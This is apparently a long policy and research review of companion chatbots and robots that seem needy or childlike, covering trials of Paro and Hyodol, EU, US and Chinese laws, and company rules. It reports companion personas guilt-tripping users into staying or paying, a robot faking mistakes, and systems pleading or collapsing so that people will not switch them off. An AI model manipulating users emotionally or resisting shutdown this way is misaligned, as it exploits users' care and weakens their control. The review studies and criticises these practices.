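| Paro compared with | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A stuffed toy lion | 30 | People talked more to Paro and showed more positive expressions |
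| A reading group | 9 in each group | Quality of life and pleasure rose with Paro, but so did wandering |
| Crafts, films or bingo | 17 in each group | No main effect on quality of life, and slightly less depression and loneliness with Paro |
| A resident dog | Part of the bingo study | People touched and talked to Paro more than the dog |

The lion is the most useful comparison for an age cue because, like Paro, it is soft and animal-shaped, but it doesn't react. Paro's advantage over it suggests that responsiveness matters. The bingo result is more sobering, since bingo is cheap and gets people talking to each other.

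A newer trial, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (2026), randomly assigned six facilities to use Paro once or three times a week for a month, without health professionals running the sessions. All 85 participants had dementia. The burden on caregivers fell significantly with three sessions a week, but the improvement in residents' symptoms was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). The researchers attribute this to the small sample. With only six facilities, one good manager could have affected the result. Every facility used Paro, so the trial compared two frequencies of use and had no comparison group without the robotic seal.

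Paro also doesn't suit everyone. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* summarises a study in which people with milder impairment and less agitation benefited more. The study's researchers advised against using Paro with very agitated people. Many people with dementia can't fill in questionnaires, so studies often depend on observers. *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People with Mild/Moderate Dementia* warns that this can introduce bias. Observers who see a participant with the robot know which group that person is in.

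There is reasonably good evidence that Paro gives people some pleasant time, but only weak evidence that it improves their lives more than other kinds of attention would.

### Whether it has to seem young

ElliQ, an American device that looks like a lamp, offers similar companionship and safety monitoring to Hyodol and could probably do much of what Hyodol does. It would be a natural comparison in a trial, but none of the Hyodol studies reviewed here made that comparison.

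An alarm can also remind people to take a pill, and talking to the doll predicted improvement but touching it did not, so the benefits may not depend on its childlike form. The form could still matter if it encourages people to start talking to the doll or to keep using it. A town could test this by lending some people Hyodol and others a device with an adult voice but the same conversation software and reminders. Half of each kind should ask for attention, to separate the effect of seeming needy from the effect of seeming young.

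### Robots for children to teach

Robots for children are made needy for a different reason, so that the children can teach them. Fumihide Tanaka proposed the "care-receiving robot" in 2009, according to the University of Tsukuba's *care receiving robot*. Tanaka and Shizuko Matsuzoe first tried it at an English school for Japanese children aged three to six, who taught it English verbs. Tanaka told CNN (2018), "This is the complete opposite of a tutor robot", and compared it to a younger brother or sister.

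The robot makes mistakes on purpose, which *Progressive Development of an Autonomous Robot through Parallel Comparison* (Matsuzoe, Kuzuoka and Tanaka, 2014) calls a "weak behavior". When it gets a word wrong, a child gets practice from having to notice the error, remember the right answer and find a way to show it. The child may also be relieved that the robot knows less than the class does.

Tanaka's laboratory says its tests confirmed that the robot helps children learn "very effectively", but the laboratory invented the robot and says it is being commercialised. In the early tests, children played with the robot one at a time, which gave little evidence of its practical value in a class, so the team then tested it with groups of five- and six-year-olds in a kindergarten.

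Later researchers have built robots that really learn. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), the robot gives an answer, the child marks it right or wrong, and the program becomes more likely to choose answers the child has approved. Primary school children who taught the robot French remembered more than children who practised alone on a tablet. But a robot is also more exciting than a tablet, so a robot that quizzed the children would be a fairer comparison, because only the teaching would differ.

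The same paper describes earlier work in which children taught a robot much as they taught a younger child. This supports Tanaka's comparison with a little brother or sister, but it doesn't show that the robot has to look young. An adult-looking robot that was very bad at French might work just as well.

A robot that fakes its mistakes deceives the children, if only mildly. A robot that actually learns from the children doesn't need to fake anything, and it stops needing help once it has mastered the lesson, whereas Hyodol keeps asking for pats on the head for as long as it works.

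### Bins that can't pick up rubbish

Michio Okada, a roboticist at Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, builds what he calls "weak robots". The best known is a bin on wheels with no arms. It rolls up to a piece of rubbish and wobbles, and if somebody drops the rubbish in, it bows slightly. Okada models his robots on babies, who can do almost nothing for themselves but get what they need by getting the people around them to help.

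The bin works because a passer-by can see in a couple of seconds what it is meant to do, why it can't, and how to finish the job. It has no stated age and doesn't look like a child, so it comes closer than Hyodol or Paro to testing the effect of need alone. Children help it, which suggests designers can prompt cooperation without a babyish face or a sad story.

Researchers at the same university also put Toi, a robot shaped like a toy box, into an elementary school class. The children became attached to it, imagined what it found difficult and experimented with ways to help. Questionnaires, interviews and things the children made provide good evidence of how they responded, but don't show that they learned more than they would have from an ordinary project.

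It is also uncertain whether the bin makes a park cleaner, because people may help a new robot out of curiosity and ignore it a month later. An ordinary bin in the right place might collect as much trash. The robot's request for help is honest, since it can't pick anything up, and people who walk past it have no reason to feel guilty.

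## What laws and company rules already restrict

Most rules in this area protect vulnerable users, such as children and old people, and very few deal with systems that seem vulnerable. A ban on "exploiting vulnerabilities" refers to the user's vulnerabilities, though it is easy to misread as covering a chatbot that pretends to be frightened.

Suppose a companion app has a character that looks and talks like a seven-year-old. When the user says goodnight, it replies, "I'll be lonely if you go." The user could be a girl of 12 or a man of 40. Whether the reply is legal depends mostly on which of them receives it and where they live, and hardly at all on how old the character seems. (Sexual content involving childlike characters is a separate matter, which many countries' criminal laws and most companies' policies prohibit.)

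### The European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" (Article 5(1)(a)) and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" (Article 5(1)(b)). Both bans have applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

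A system's apparent vulnerability could bring it under only the first ban, because a show of weakness can be a manipulative technique regardless of who the user is. In the second ban, "age" means the user's age, not the system's.

The European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* sets out four conditions that must all hold for the manipulation ban to apply. Someone must market, supply or use the system. The system must use a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distorted behaviour must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

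The lonely character might well meet the second condition. The Commission counts techniques that people notice but can't resist, so the company couldn't defend itself just by pointing out that the man knows he is talking to software. The Commission also counts unintended manipulation, such as a habit that a model picked up from its training data. This matters for companion apps because the company may not have planned a clingy reply. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider has taken proper precautions.

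The last two conditions are much harder to meet. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a needy goodbye kept people for less than half a minute longer than a polite one. The Commission excludes minor influences, and it treats short-term, reversible effects as less significant unless they happen often. The ban would therefore be more likely to cover a character that pleaded every night for a year than one that pleaded once. The Commission's example is a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent on it, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour or harm to others. The Act can apply to a needy companion, but only in serious cases, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

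The exploitation ban also requires significant harm, though a lesser harm may count as significant when the victim is a child. It could protect the girl, and the Commission notes that children easily become attached to AI systems. It wouldn't protect the man unless he had a disability or belonged to a disadvantaged social or economic group. Loneliness and grief aren't on the ban's list of vulnerabilities, and the Commission excludes any that aren't listed.

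The ban would protect an old person living alone because of their age, but it doesn't make a doll like Hyodol illegal. The Commission's example of a banned care robot forces older people into activities against their will and seriously damages their mental health. The Commission adds that the ban doesn't affect assistive robots in general.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which applies alongside the AI Act, has a lower threshold. It can ban a practice that is likely to make an average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, even if the practice causes no significant harm. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive counts continuing to use a service as one of these decisions, so the ban might cover a persona's plea to keep chatting even if the user loses only time.

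The directive's blacklist also bans a trader from telling consumers that his job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. This protects adults of any age from sellers who appeal to their pity, which is closer to the man's situation than anything in the AI Act. But the ban covers only that sales pitch, and a chatbot has no livelihood to lose. It would fit better if a character said the company would delete it unless the user renewed his subscription, though a court would still have to stretch the wording or rely on the directive's general rules.

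The AI Act also requires chatbot providers to disclose that their products aren't human. IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* gives August 2, 2026, as the date this requirement starts. Disclosure corrects a false belief about what the character is, but some of Li's participants comforted a chatbot while saying it had no feelings.

### Companion laws in the United States

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted 12 states with laws on companion chatbots as of September 2026. The laws in California, New York and Hawaii were already in effect. The other nine take effect in 2027, so some of the most relevant provisions were not yet in force in December 2026.

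The California Legislature's analysis *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025) described the bill as an attempt to address "the emotional manipulation risks posed by companion chatbots", but the enacted *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has no clause on emotional manipulation. It requires operators to have a protocol for users who mention suicide, and to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit images. The law does not prohibit a chatbot from telling users, including minors, that it will be lonely.

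New York's law has a similar focus on transparency and safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). Tobey and colleagues write that it has no extra protections for minors.

Washington and Oregon come closest to banning chatbots from acting lonely when a user says goodbye. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures against a list of "manipulative engagement techniques", including "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to end a conversation, cut down on use, or delete their account. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a similar clause on unsolicited messages, which also covers any other attempt "to arouse guilt or sympathy in the user". Both laws take effect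 on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

These clauses are about systems that seem vulnerable, and the words "guilt or sympathy" closely describe what a vulnerability cue is meant to produce. But they protect only minors. Oregon's clause applies if the operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is under 18. Washington's applies if the operator knows this or if the chatbot is "directed to minors". The operator of the girl's app would therefore have to take reasonable measures to prevent the message, but the operator of the man's app would not.

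The character's apparent age might matter indirectly under Washington's law. The law doesn't define "directed to minors", but US federal rules on children's online privacy use a similar phrase, and list animated characters and the age of models among the signs that a website is aimed at children. If a court borrowed that approach, a company whose companion had a child's face could find it harder to argue that it had made the product for adults. The face would be evidence about the audience, but the law still wouldn't restrict it.

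Both goodbye clauses apply only when the user has shown a wish to leave or cut down. If the character opens the next day's chat with "I was so lonely without you", a different clause would have to cover it. Washington's list includes prompting the user to return for companionship, and the list isn't exhaustive. Oregon's law requires operators to prevent statements to minors that "simulate emotional dependence on the user", at any point in the conversation. But it gives these as an example of statements that would make a reasonable person think they were talking to a human, so a company could argue that nobody would mistake its cartoon child for a person, however dependent it sounded.

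The word "unsolicited", which Washington's version does not include, creates another loophole in Oregon's goodbye clause. If the girl asks, "Will you miss me?", the character's answer is arguably solicited.

Washington also restricts requests for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". This would cover a character that says it can't stay friends without a paid upgrade, but probably not one that merely expresses delight when the user buys it a new outfit, as Rauh and colleagues found Replika does.

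Colorado's law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from producing responses for minors that simulate "emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports", whether or not the user is saying goodbye. It also requires companies to estimate users' ages, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*. That makes it harder for them to claim they didn't know a user was a minor. In August 2026 the state's attorney general proposed rules for judging whether a company's measures were reasonable, taking into account its testing, monitoring and record-keeping. Connecticut is stricter and bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors at all if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

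These laws apply only to systems that meet their definitions of a companion. Washington's definition requires a "natural language interface", which excludes Paro because it only squeals. The law would probably cover a talking doll like Hyodol if it were sold there, because the exemption for smart speakers doesn't extend to devices that sustain a relationship. Oregon's exemption for stand-alone voice assistants has no such condition. Its definition requires a companion to remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue, so a needy character with no memory wouldn't qualify.

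Users can sue under some of these laws. Oregon and California allow damages of $1,000 per violation, or the actual loss if greater. Washington treats a breach as an unfair or deceptive practice under its consumer protection act, and Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* notes that this gives individuals a right to sue.

### China

China's measures on human-like interactive AI took effect on July 15, 2026, and several of their restrictions protect adults as well as minors. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates the measures in full into Japanese, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarizes them in English.

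Article 19 is the most useful one for the example. When a user asks to leave, by voice, keyword or button, the provider must promptly stop the service and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. The man of 40 gets the same protection as the girl. The article applies to any tactic the character uses, so it covers a cliffhanger, which the goodbye clauses in Washington and Oregon don't mention. But a character that says "I'll be lonely" and then closes the session has arguably complied, even if the user feels guilty.

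Article 8 contains two broader bans. The first covers services that pander to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage real relationships. Neediness doesn't fit this ban very well, since sulking when the user leaves isn't obviously pandering. The second covers emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their interests. It would fit a character that begs for money better than one that asks the user to stay five more minutes. Article 10 also bars providers from aiming to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.

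Article 14 regulates the character's role, which none of the American laws discussed here does except for romantic partners. Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives or virtual partners. If the seven-year-old character is the girl's virtual little sister, the service is illegal however the character behaves. It is less clear whether the ban covers a friend from school. The ban depends on the character's relationship to the user, so a virtual grandfather would also be illegal.

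The policy for old people is almost the reverse. Article 6 encourages companies to develop companionship for them, and Article 15 requires companies only to provide guidance, warn clearly about risks and help promptly with problems. A December 2025 draft would have barred providers from simulating an older user's relatives, but the final text has no such ban. A Chinese company can therefore sell a doll that acts as an old woman's grandchild, as long as the doll doesn't manipulate her or keep talking when she wants to stop.

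董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for using a single criterion to decide which groups are vulnerable, and propose considering people's mental state. That would help a depressed 40-year-old man, who gets none of the special protections for the young and the old. But it would still address only the user's condition, not the character's apparent condition.

The penalties are small by European standards. Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious breaches or refusal to correct them, and can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which a large company would probably fear more.

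### Principles and standards for robots

In 2010, well before companion apps became popular, two British research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, brought together a group that drew up five principles of robotics. The fourth is that robots are manufactured artefacts and "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users". A version for the general public refers to "the illusion of emotions and intent".

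This principle links the two kinds of vulnerability. Under it, a robot's apparent feelings can be a means of exploitation, but only when the user is vulnerable. It calls for the robot's machine nature to be transparent. Okada's bin meets that standard because anyone can see that it has no arms, but a doll that tells a woman with dementia it waited for her all day seems questionable. The principles have no legal force.

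The British standard BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, lists deception and needless human likeness among the hazards that designers should assess. It is voluntary, and following it involves judging risks, so a designer could keep a babyish face after deciding that its benefits justified it. Other robot standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots, are mainly about physical safety. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes China's new standards system for humanoid robots as a response to questions of physical safety and liability.

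### Company rules

Many companion apps run on another company's language model, so the model maker's rules can affect what a character says. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on users' ties to the real world, which discourages responses that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, including when a user sees the assistant as a companion. The Model Spec also rules out psychological manipulation in pursuit of the model's own agenda. A later update added principles for teenage users.

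Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets businesses give Claude a persona with its own name and personality. They may not use it to manipulate users against their own interests, for example by exploiting their emotions. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude because it does them good, as a trusted friend does, and not out of compulsion. The constitution also allows Claude to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant.

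"I'll be lonely if you go" seems to fail that last test, because the app's writers made up the loneliness. But the constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere statements, not role-play, and the man may have asked for a story about a clingy child. Whether the line is acceptable would then depend on its effect on him. It may be harmless in a story he enjoys, but manipulative if it keeps him from going to bed. Unlike the American goodbye clauses, both documents cover adults. Neither sets a minimum apparent age for a persona, outside the rules on sexual content. Both describe how the companies want their models to behave, and a model may not follow them consistently in a long role-play.

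Companion app makers have mostly restricted who can use their products. Character.ai stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025, and Replika's terms admit only adults. If these limits work, they keep minors away from the characters, but they don't restrict what the characters say to adults. De Freitas and colleagues found that both apps sent manipulative replies when users said goodbye.

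### Cues that no rule addresses

The rules look quite different when sorted by cue. The table leaves out the AI Act, which would restrict any of these cues only if it caused or was likely to cause significant harm.

| What the character does | Washington and Oregon, minors only | China, all ages unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| Says it will be lonely as the user leaves | Restricted | Restricted if it obstructs the exit |
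| Says it was lonely while the user was away | Probably restricted | Only if it leads to dependence or a harmful decision |
| Says the friendship depends on a purchase | Restricted in Washington, less clear in Oregon | Restricted if it manipulates users into harmful decisions |
| Looks and sounds like a small child | Not restricted | Not restricted, unless it is a minor's virtual relative |
| Seems old and frail | Not restricted | Not restricted, unless it is a minor's virtual relative |

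Apparent age is therefore almost unregulated. No rule described here prohibits a company from giving a banking assistant the face and voice of a child, as long as nothing sexual is involved. In 2026, California's Senate passed a bill for a moratorium on companion chatbots in toys, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. The bill would remove some childlike characters from the market, though it targets these toys because of who plays with them.

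Laws and company rules address cues that might increase deference even less than cues that invite care. Several states bar chatbots from claiming to be mental health professionals, and Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado extends this to other licensed professions, including dietitians and attorneys. An avatar that calls itself a doctor could break such a rule. Grey hair, a deep voice and a printed age of 60 are not claims to hold a licence, although the survey in Changsha suggests that people find a doctor labelled 60 more credible.

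Nonverbal cues are another gap. The companion laws focus on conversation, and their examples are mostly things a chatbot says. If a manufacturer programmed a robotic arm like Oberlender and Erel's to collapse pitifully so that people would hesitate to switch it off, little besides general consumer law would restrict it.

The rules barely cover how a company shuts down a character. China's Article 20 requires providers to give notice before they stop a service, or to publish a notice promptly if they can't. That might have given Moxie's owners more time, but it doesn't prevent a company from having the character plead for its life during the notice period, while parents are deciding whether to pay to keep it running.

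## Should developers restrict cues that draw on caregiving?

Existing laws mostly let companies make a system look like a child, and in many places let them have it plead with adults. Some researchers think developers should restrict such cues anyway. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to proposing a general rule, which is that companions should avoid expressing vulnerability, fear or suffering by default. It suggests possible exceptions for an AI pet whose need for care does its owner more good than harm, and for a system whose designers genuinely believe it deserves protection for its own sake.

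Knox and colleagues call much of their analysis speculative, and they tested none of their hypotheses. For a restriction to be justified, four things would have to be true:

1. The cues reliably make people want to care for a system.
2. Caring changes people's choices in ways that cost them something.
3. The cues work through an instinct, or through a false belief that the system needs something.
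4. Restricting the cues would prevent more harm than it causes.

All four conditions have to hold for the same cue. If a babyish face evokes care but harms no one, evidence about chatbots that beg doesn't justify banning it.

### Whether the cues evoke care

Sherry Turkle of MIT began field research in 1997 on toys and robots that seem to need people. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007), she calls nurturance the "killer app" for getting people to bond with computers. In one of the studies, 30 children took home Furbies, furry toys that start out speaking their own language and gradually switch to English. Most became attached to their Furby and believed they had taught it English. When the toys began to break, most children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured".

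One objection to restricting these cues is that many people are unmoved by them. Thirty of the 43 people who heard the Nao robot beg still switched it off, and some older people returned a doll they had been given for free. Turkle also didn't compare the Furby with a toy that children could teach but that never asked for anything, so the hours children spent with the Furby may explain much of their attachment.

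However, a cue can be worth restricting even if it works on only some users. A company with a million users can profit from a plea that influences 5% of them, and those people may be unusually lonely or inclined to see minds in machines. Statements of need do seem to influence some users, but the evidence for a childlike appearance is weaker because it comes mostly from picture ratings and one-minute sessions with plush toys.

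### What caring costs the user

In 2019 Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell, researchers in New Zealand, called cuteness in home robots a dark pattern. Perugia and colleagues summarise Lacey and Caudwell's three reasons. People may start using a cute robot on impulse, without thinking about the terms of service. Babyish features may conceal data collection, since big eyes often hide cameras. A robot that seems weak may also give its owner a false sense of control.

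The most original point is about control, which Lacey and Caudwell developed in a 2017 article for The Conversation. They observed that designers had deliberately "stunted or enfeebled" robots such as Jibo and Kuri. Some home robots had no limbs, and others couldn't speak or move. The owner of a helpless robot feels in charge, but the manufacturer decides what the robot records. The law professor Ryan Calo has a similar worry about newer products. In *House Robots Are Coming—and They Will Be Dangerously Cute*, he describes the Familiar, a furry, dog-sized robot from one of the Roomba's creators, which wanders from room to room logging information about its owners.

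These suspicions are reasonable, but Lacey and Caudwell's reasons don't establish that cuteness causes the harm. A manufacturer could hide a camera equally well behind stern eyes. Robot arms are expensive and hard to make safe, so a manufacturer may have sensible reasons to leave them out. Lacey and Caudwell also say that the appeal of cute products is short-lived, which would limit how long a manufacturer could exploit it. According to Built In's *Why Are Robots So Freaking Cute?*, some research in elder care even suggests that people are less receptive to suggestions from cute robots.

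Similar arguments about apps also lack a direct test. *Dark Patterns of Cuteness* (2023) warns that large eyes, childlike voices and tilted heads in learning apps can lead children to accept an app uncritically and expose them to invasions of privacy. Stockman, O'Connell and Nottingham (2024), in *When it's Cute but also Dark*, suggest that the cute design of the game FarmVille 3 may be a dark pattern, but they analysed the game, not its effect on players. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving people the same device in a cute or a plain casing and recording how many read the terms or switch off the microphone.

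The evidence of harm is stronger for personas that express need. One woman used up her free messages trying to win back a sulking companion, then paid for more. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* quotes an account in which a user who liked someone at school felt guilty about acting on it, as if that would hurt the chatbot. These cases show that such harm occurs, but not how common it is.

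A defender of needy companions could reply that caring always involves some sacrifice. Dog owners spend money and get up early, and most of them don't think the dog has manipulated them. Even without AI, marketers take advantage of people's love for their pets and children, as Literary Hub's *On What Emotional Attachment to Robots Might Mean for the Future* points out.

Scheutz points out in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* that empathy and guilt normally restrain people who receive care. A friend who keeps borrowing money will usually start to feel bad about it, but a robot most likely won't. Scheutz imagines a hacker who takes over a household robot and uses the owner's affection for it to sell products. The manufacturer could do the same without needing to hack the robot. Dula, Rosero and Phillips (2023) share this concern about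 one-sided bonds in *Identifying Dark Patterns in Social Robot Behavior*, particularly when the users are children or old people.

The comparison with dogs also leaves out what the user could have had instead. Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if its user would have been better off without it or with a more responsibly designed one. In their example of a better design, the companion responds to the user's absence with "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." If users would enjoy that companion just as much, the needy version takes up more of their time and makes them feel guilty with no added benefit. This holds even for users who are happier with a needy companion than with none.

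Protectiveness can also affect people other than the user. Knox and colleagues describe an "empathic shutdown problem", in which people refuse to switch off a companion even though they believe it is dangerous. They point to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after revealing confidential information while campaigning for the rights of the chatbot LaMDA. The experiments on switching off robots provide little evidence about this problem, because nobody told the participants that the robot was dangerous. The protests over GPT-4o are a closer example, since users persuaded OpenAI to reverse a shutdown, though some of them just preferred the model's writing.

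### Instinct and false belief

Telling people the truth about a machine may not stop them from responding to caregiving cues, because the cues may not work only by creating false beliefs. In 2001, Turkle and colleagues studied 30 children aged 5 to 13 with Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. One of Cog's arms was broken, and the children tried to make it comfortable and wanted to sing and dance to cheer it up. Cog's main developer then spent about half an hour explaining to each child how it tracked eye movements and imitated people, and showed them its instructions scrolling down a screen. Within minutes, the children were treating Cog as a playmate again.

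Adults can also hold both ideas at once, though children may find it easier. The user who felt guilty about the chatbot knew that it "was not real", and some of the people who comforted Li's chatbot said it had no feelings. So at least part of the influence doesn't depend on users believing that the chatbot is real or has feelings.

That makes disclosure a weak remedy, but it invites the objection that acting on instinct isn't a mistake in itself. People cry at films about invented characters, and hardly anyone thinks the director has wronged them. If users know that a companion is a program and feel tender towards it anyway, they may just be enjoying a story.

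The argument against a chatbot's plea depends on whether anyone needs the help. A film that makes people cry doesn't usually ask them to decide anything while they are crying, but a companion that says "Please don't leave" uses the user's concern to influence a decision, such as whether to go to bed. Its loneliness is invented and has no bearing on that decision. A charity's photograph of a hungry child also appeals to a caregiving instinct, but the child really is hungry and the donation may help.

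### If the system really has needs

AI systems might have interests, now or in the future. Knox and colleagues note that Anthropic let an outside organisation, Eleos AI Research, assess the welfare of its model Claude Opus 4 before release. If a system could suffer, a rule against pleas might suppress a genuine complaint, and users might be right to feel guilty about deleting the system.

A persona's plea is very poor evidence of suffering. By changing one line of instructions, a developer can make the same model say it is terrified of the dark or looking forward to a rest. People respond to such descriptions whether or not they are accurate. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) cites an experiment in which people gave robots more moral consideration when researchers described the robots as able to feel.

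Some pleas are also much less plausible than others. A chatbot's language model normally does not run for a user between messages, so "I was lonely all day" is almost certainly false, even if the model can feel something during a conversation. The claim that deletion matters to a system is harder to rule out, because people disagree about what would make it matter.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two policies from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Under the "emotional alignment" policy, a system should provoke emotional reactions that suit its actual capacities and moral standing. Developers therefore shouldn't make a system without needs beg, or script a system with needs to hide them behind cheerfulness. Under the "excluded middle" policy, developers should avoid, as far as possible, building systems whose moral standing is radically unclear.

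Emotional alignment is hard to apply when nobody knows a system's moral standing. In that case, the same overview recommends that designers avoid interfaces that encourage users to infer feelings from humanlike behaviour. A rule against pleas fits that advice, and it doesn't require the system to deny having feelings, because a reply such as "Good night" makes no claim either way.

Scheutz instead suggests requiring complex robots to have mechanisms for processing emotion, which could allow them to have feelings about themselves and others. This might give a robot a reason not to exploit its owner, but it would also risk creating the sort of system that Schwitzgebel wants developers to avoid. Companies would then be selling robots that might suffer when customers lost interest. *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022), which Scheutz later co-wrote, is more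 moderate, and recommends rethinking relationships with robots to keep the benefits of attachment while reducing its risks.

If a company came to believe that its system had interests, the company should protect those interests itself, for example by preserving the system instead of deleting it. It would be odd to make customers responsible for them by asking people to stay up late talking to the system.

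### What a restriction would cost

Restrictions could take away something people value. A user who picks a possessive vampire from a menu of personas, for example, presumably wants that behavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on AI companions as mixed. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness and dependence, while others find less loneliness or no measurable effect. The report also includes a survey of 404 regular users, whose most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity.

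What people want in the moment may differ from what they want overall. Knox and colleagues give the example of offering a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit. A company could respect both wishes by leaving a character's neediness off by default and letting adults turn it on in the settings. Users would then decide calmly in advance, rather than while a character was begging them to stay.

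Turkle would object to weighing the benefits in this way. She studied Ruth, a 72-year-old nursing home resident whose son had broken off contact with her. Ruth decided that the robotic seal Paro was sad too, and comforted herself by stroking it and telling it that life was hard. Turkle doubts that Ruth's relief settles the matter, because Paro understood nothing, and asks what kind of people we become through such relationships. Nurses and aides had deliberately hurt a former colleague of Turkle's, who was badly disabled after a car accident, but the colleague still preferred them to a robot because a person "had a story".

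Not everyone in his position would make the same choice. If Turkle is right, the argument applies to a calm adult companion as much as to a needy childlike one, since neither understands the user. It therefore supports a much broader restriction than one on age or vulnerability cues.

A general rule against cute design would also affect many things unrelated to babies. The Japanese idea of *kawaii*, roughly "cute", covers desserts and dress accessories as well as infants and puppies. Perugia and colleagues cite research in which people in both Japan and the United States preferred to be around robots designed to be cute. In another experiment they cite, viewing kawaii images made people more careful and more successful at tasks that required focused attention. These benefits are small but better documented than most of the harms that critics attribute to cute faces.

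Defining "childlike" would be harder still. A stated age of seven is easy to check, but large eyes, a high voice and a small body are all matters of degree, and some adults have all three. Robot animals complicate the definition further. *The Prevalence and Potential Problem of Cuteness in Zoomorphic Robots* (Voysey, Baillie and colleagues, 2025) compares baby schema features in robot dogs and real breeds, and argues that designers should think harder about the drawbacks of cuteness. A regulator would have to decide whether a robot puppy counts as a childlike persona and, if so, whether a robot pug also counts. Asking a panel of users wouldn't necessarily help, since people from different countries disagreed by as much as 11 years about the age of one avatar.

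A plea is much easier to recognise than a cute face. A rule against pleas would leave most companions, toys and care robots on the market, with a few lines of dialogue changed. The balance of harm and benefit therefore seems to favour restricting pleas but not cute faces.

### Four levels of deception

A different approach is to ask how much a system pretends to be a person and whether its purpose justifies the pretence. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, propose four levels:

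| Level | What the system claims | Example | Where it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | A delivery robot that doesn't speak | Routine machine tasks |
| 1 | Humanlike looks or speech, while being open about being a machine | An assistant that says it is just a robot | Most applications |
| 2 | Also goals of its own | "I learn so much when you read to me!" | Where there is a strong reason, such as learning or healthier habits |
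| 3 | Also feelings or a lasting self | A robot that says it will be very upset if a patient skips medication | Rare cases, such as preventing a suicide or getting someone through chemotherapy |

Babel and colleagues want informed consent at every level, from the user or a guardian. The system would discuss its goals, the methods it may use and the risks with the user. A clause in a user agreement would not be enough. They place Replika at Level 3 because it tells people that it loves and misses them, and they say its maker should have to justify this. They present the framework as a draft to encourage reflection, not as binding rules.

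The framework is useful because it considers what a deception is for, so it can treat a plea to take chemotherapy drugs differently from a plea to keep chatting. But it ranks systems by how human they claim to be, not by how needy they seem. In one experiment, a cleaning robot asked people to move by saying "I'm just a poor cleaner who has to do its job". Babel and colleagues put this appeal to pity at Level 2. In the same experiment, the robot joked that it would like to party with the person afterwards, which they put at Level 3. A developer worried about protectiveness would probably rank the appeal to pity above the joke.

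Apparent age is not a separate factor in the framework either. A robot that looks like a toddler and one that looks like an adult would both be at Level 1 if they regularly reminded people that they were machines.

### Comparing specific rules

A rule against personas pleading when users leave or switch them off has the best support. Pleas have affected what people do in experiments, users describe feeling guilty about them, and auditors can check compliance by sending a few hundred goodbyes. The rule would need an exception for facts that matter to the user, since a care robot should be able to say that its fall alarm stops working when it is off. It would also need to cover later messages, or the character could wait until the next morning to say it was lonely. It would not stop cliffhangers, which kept people chatting longer than neediness did.

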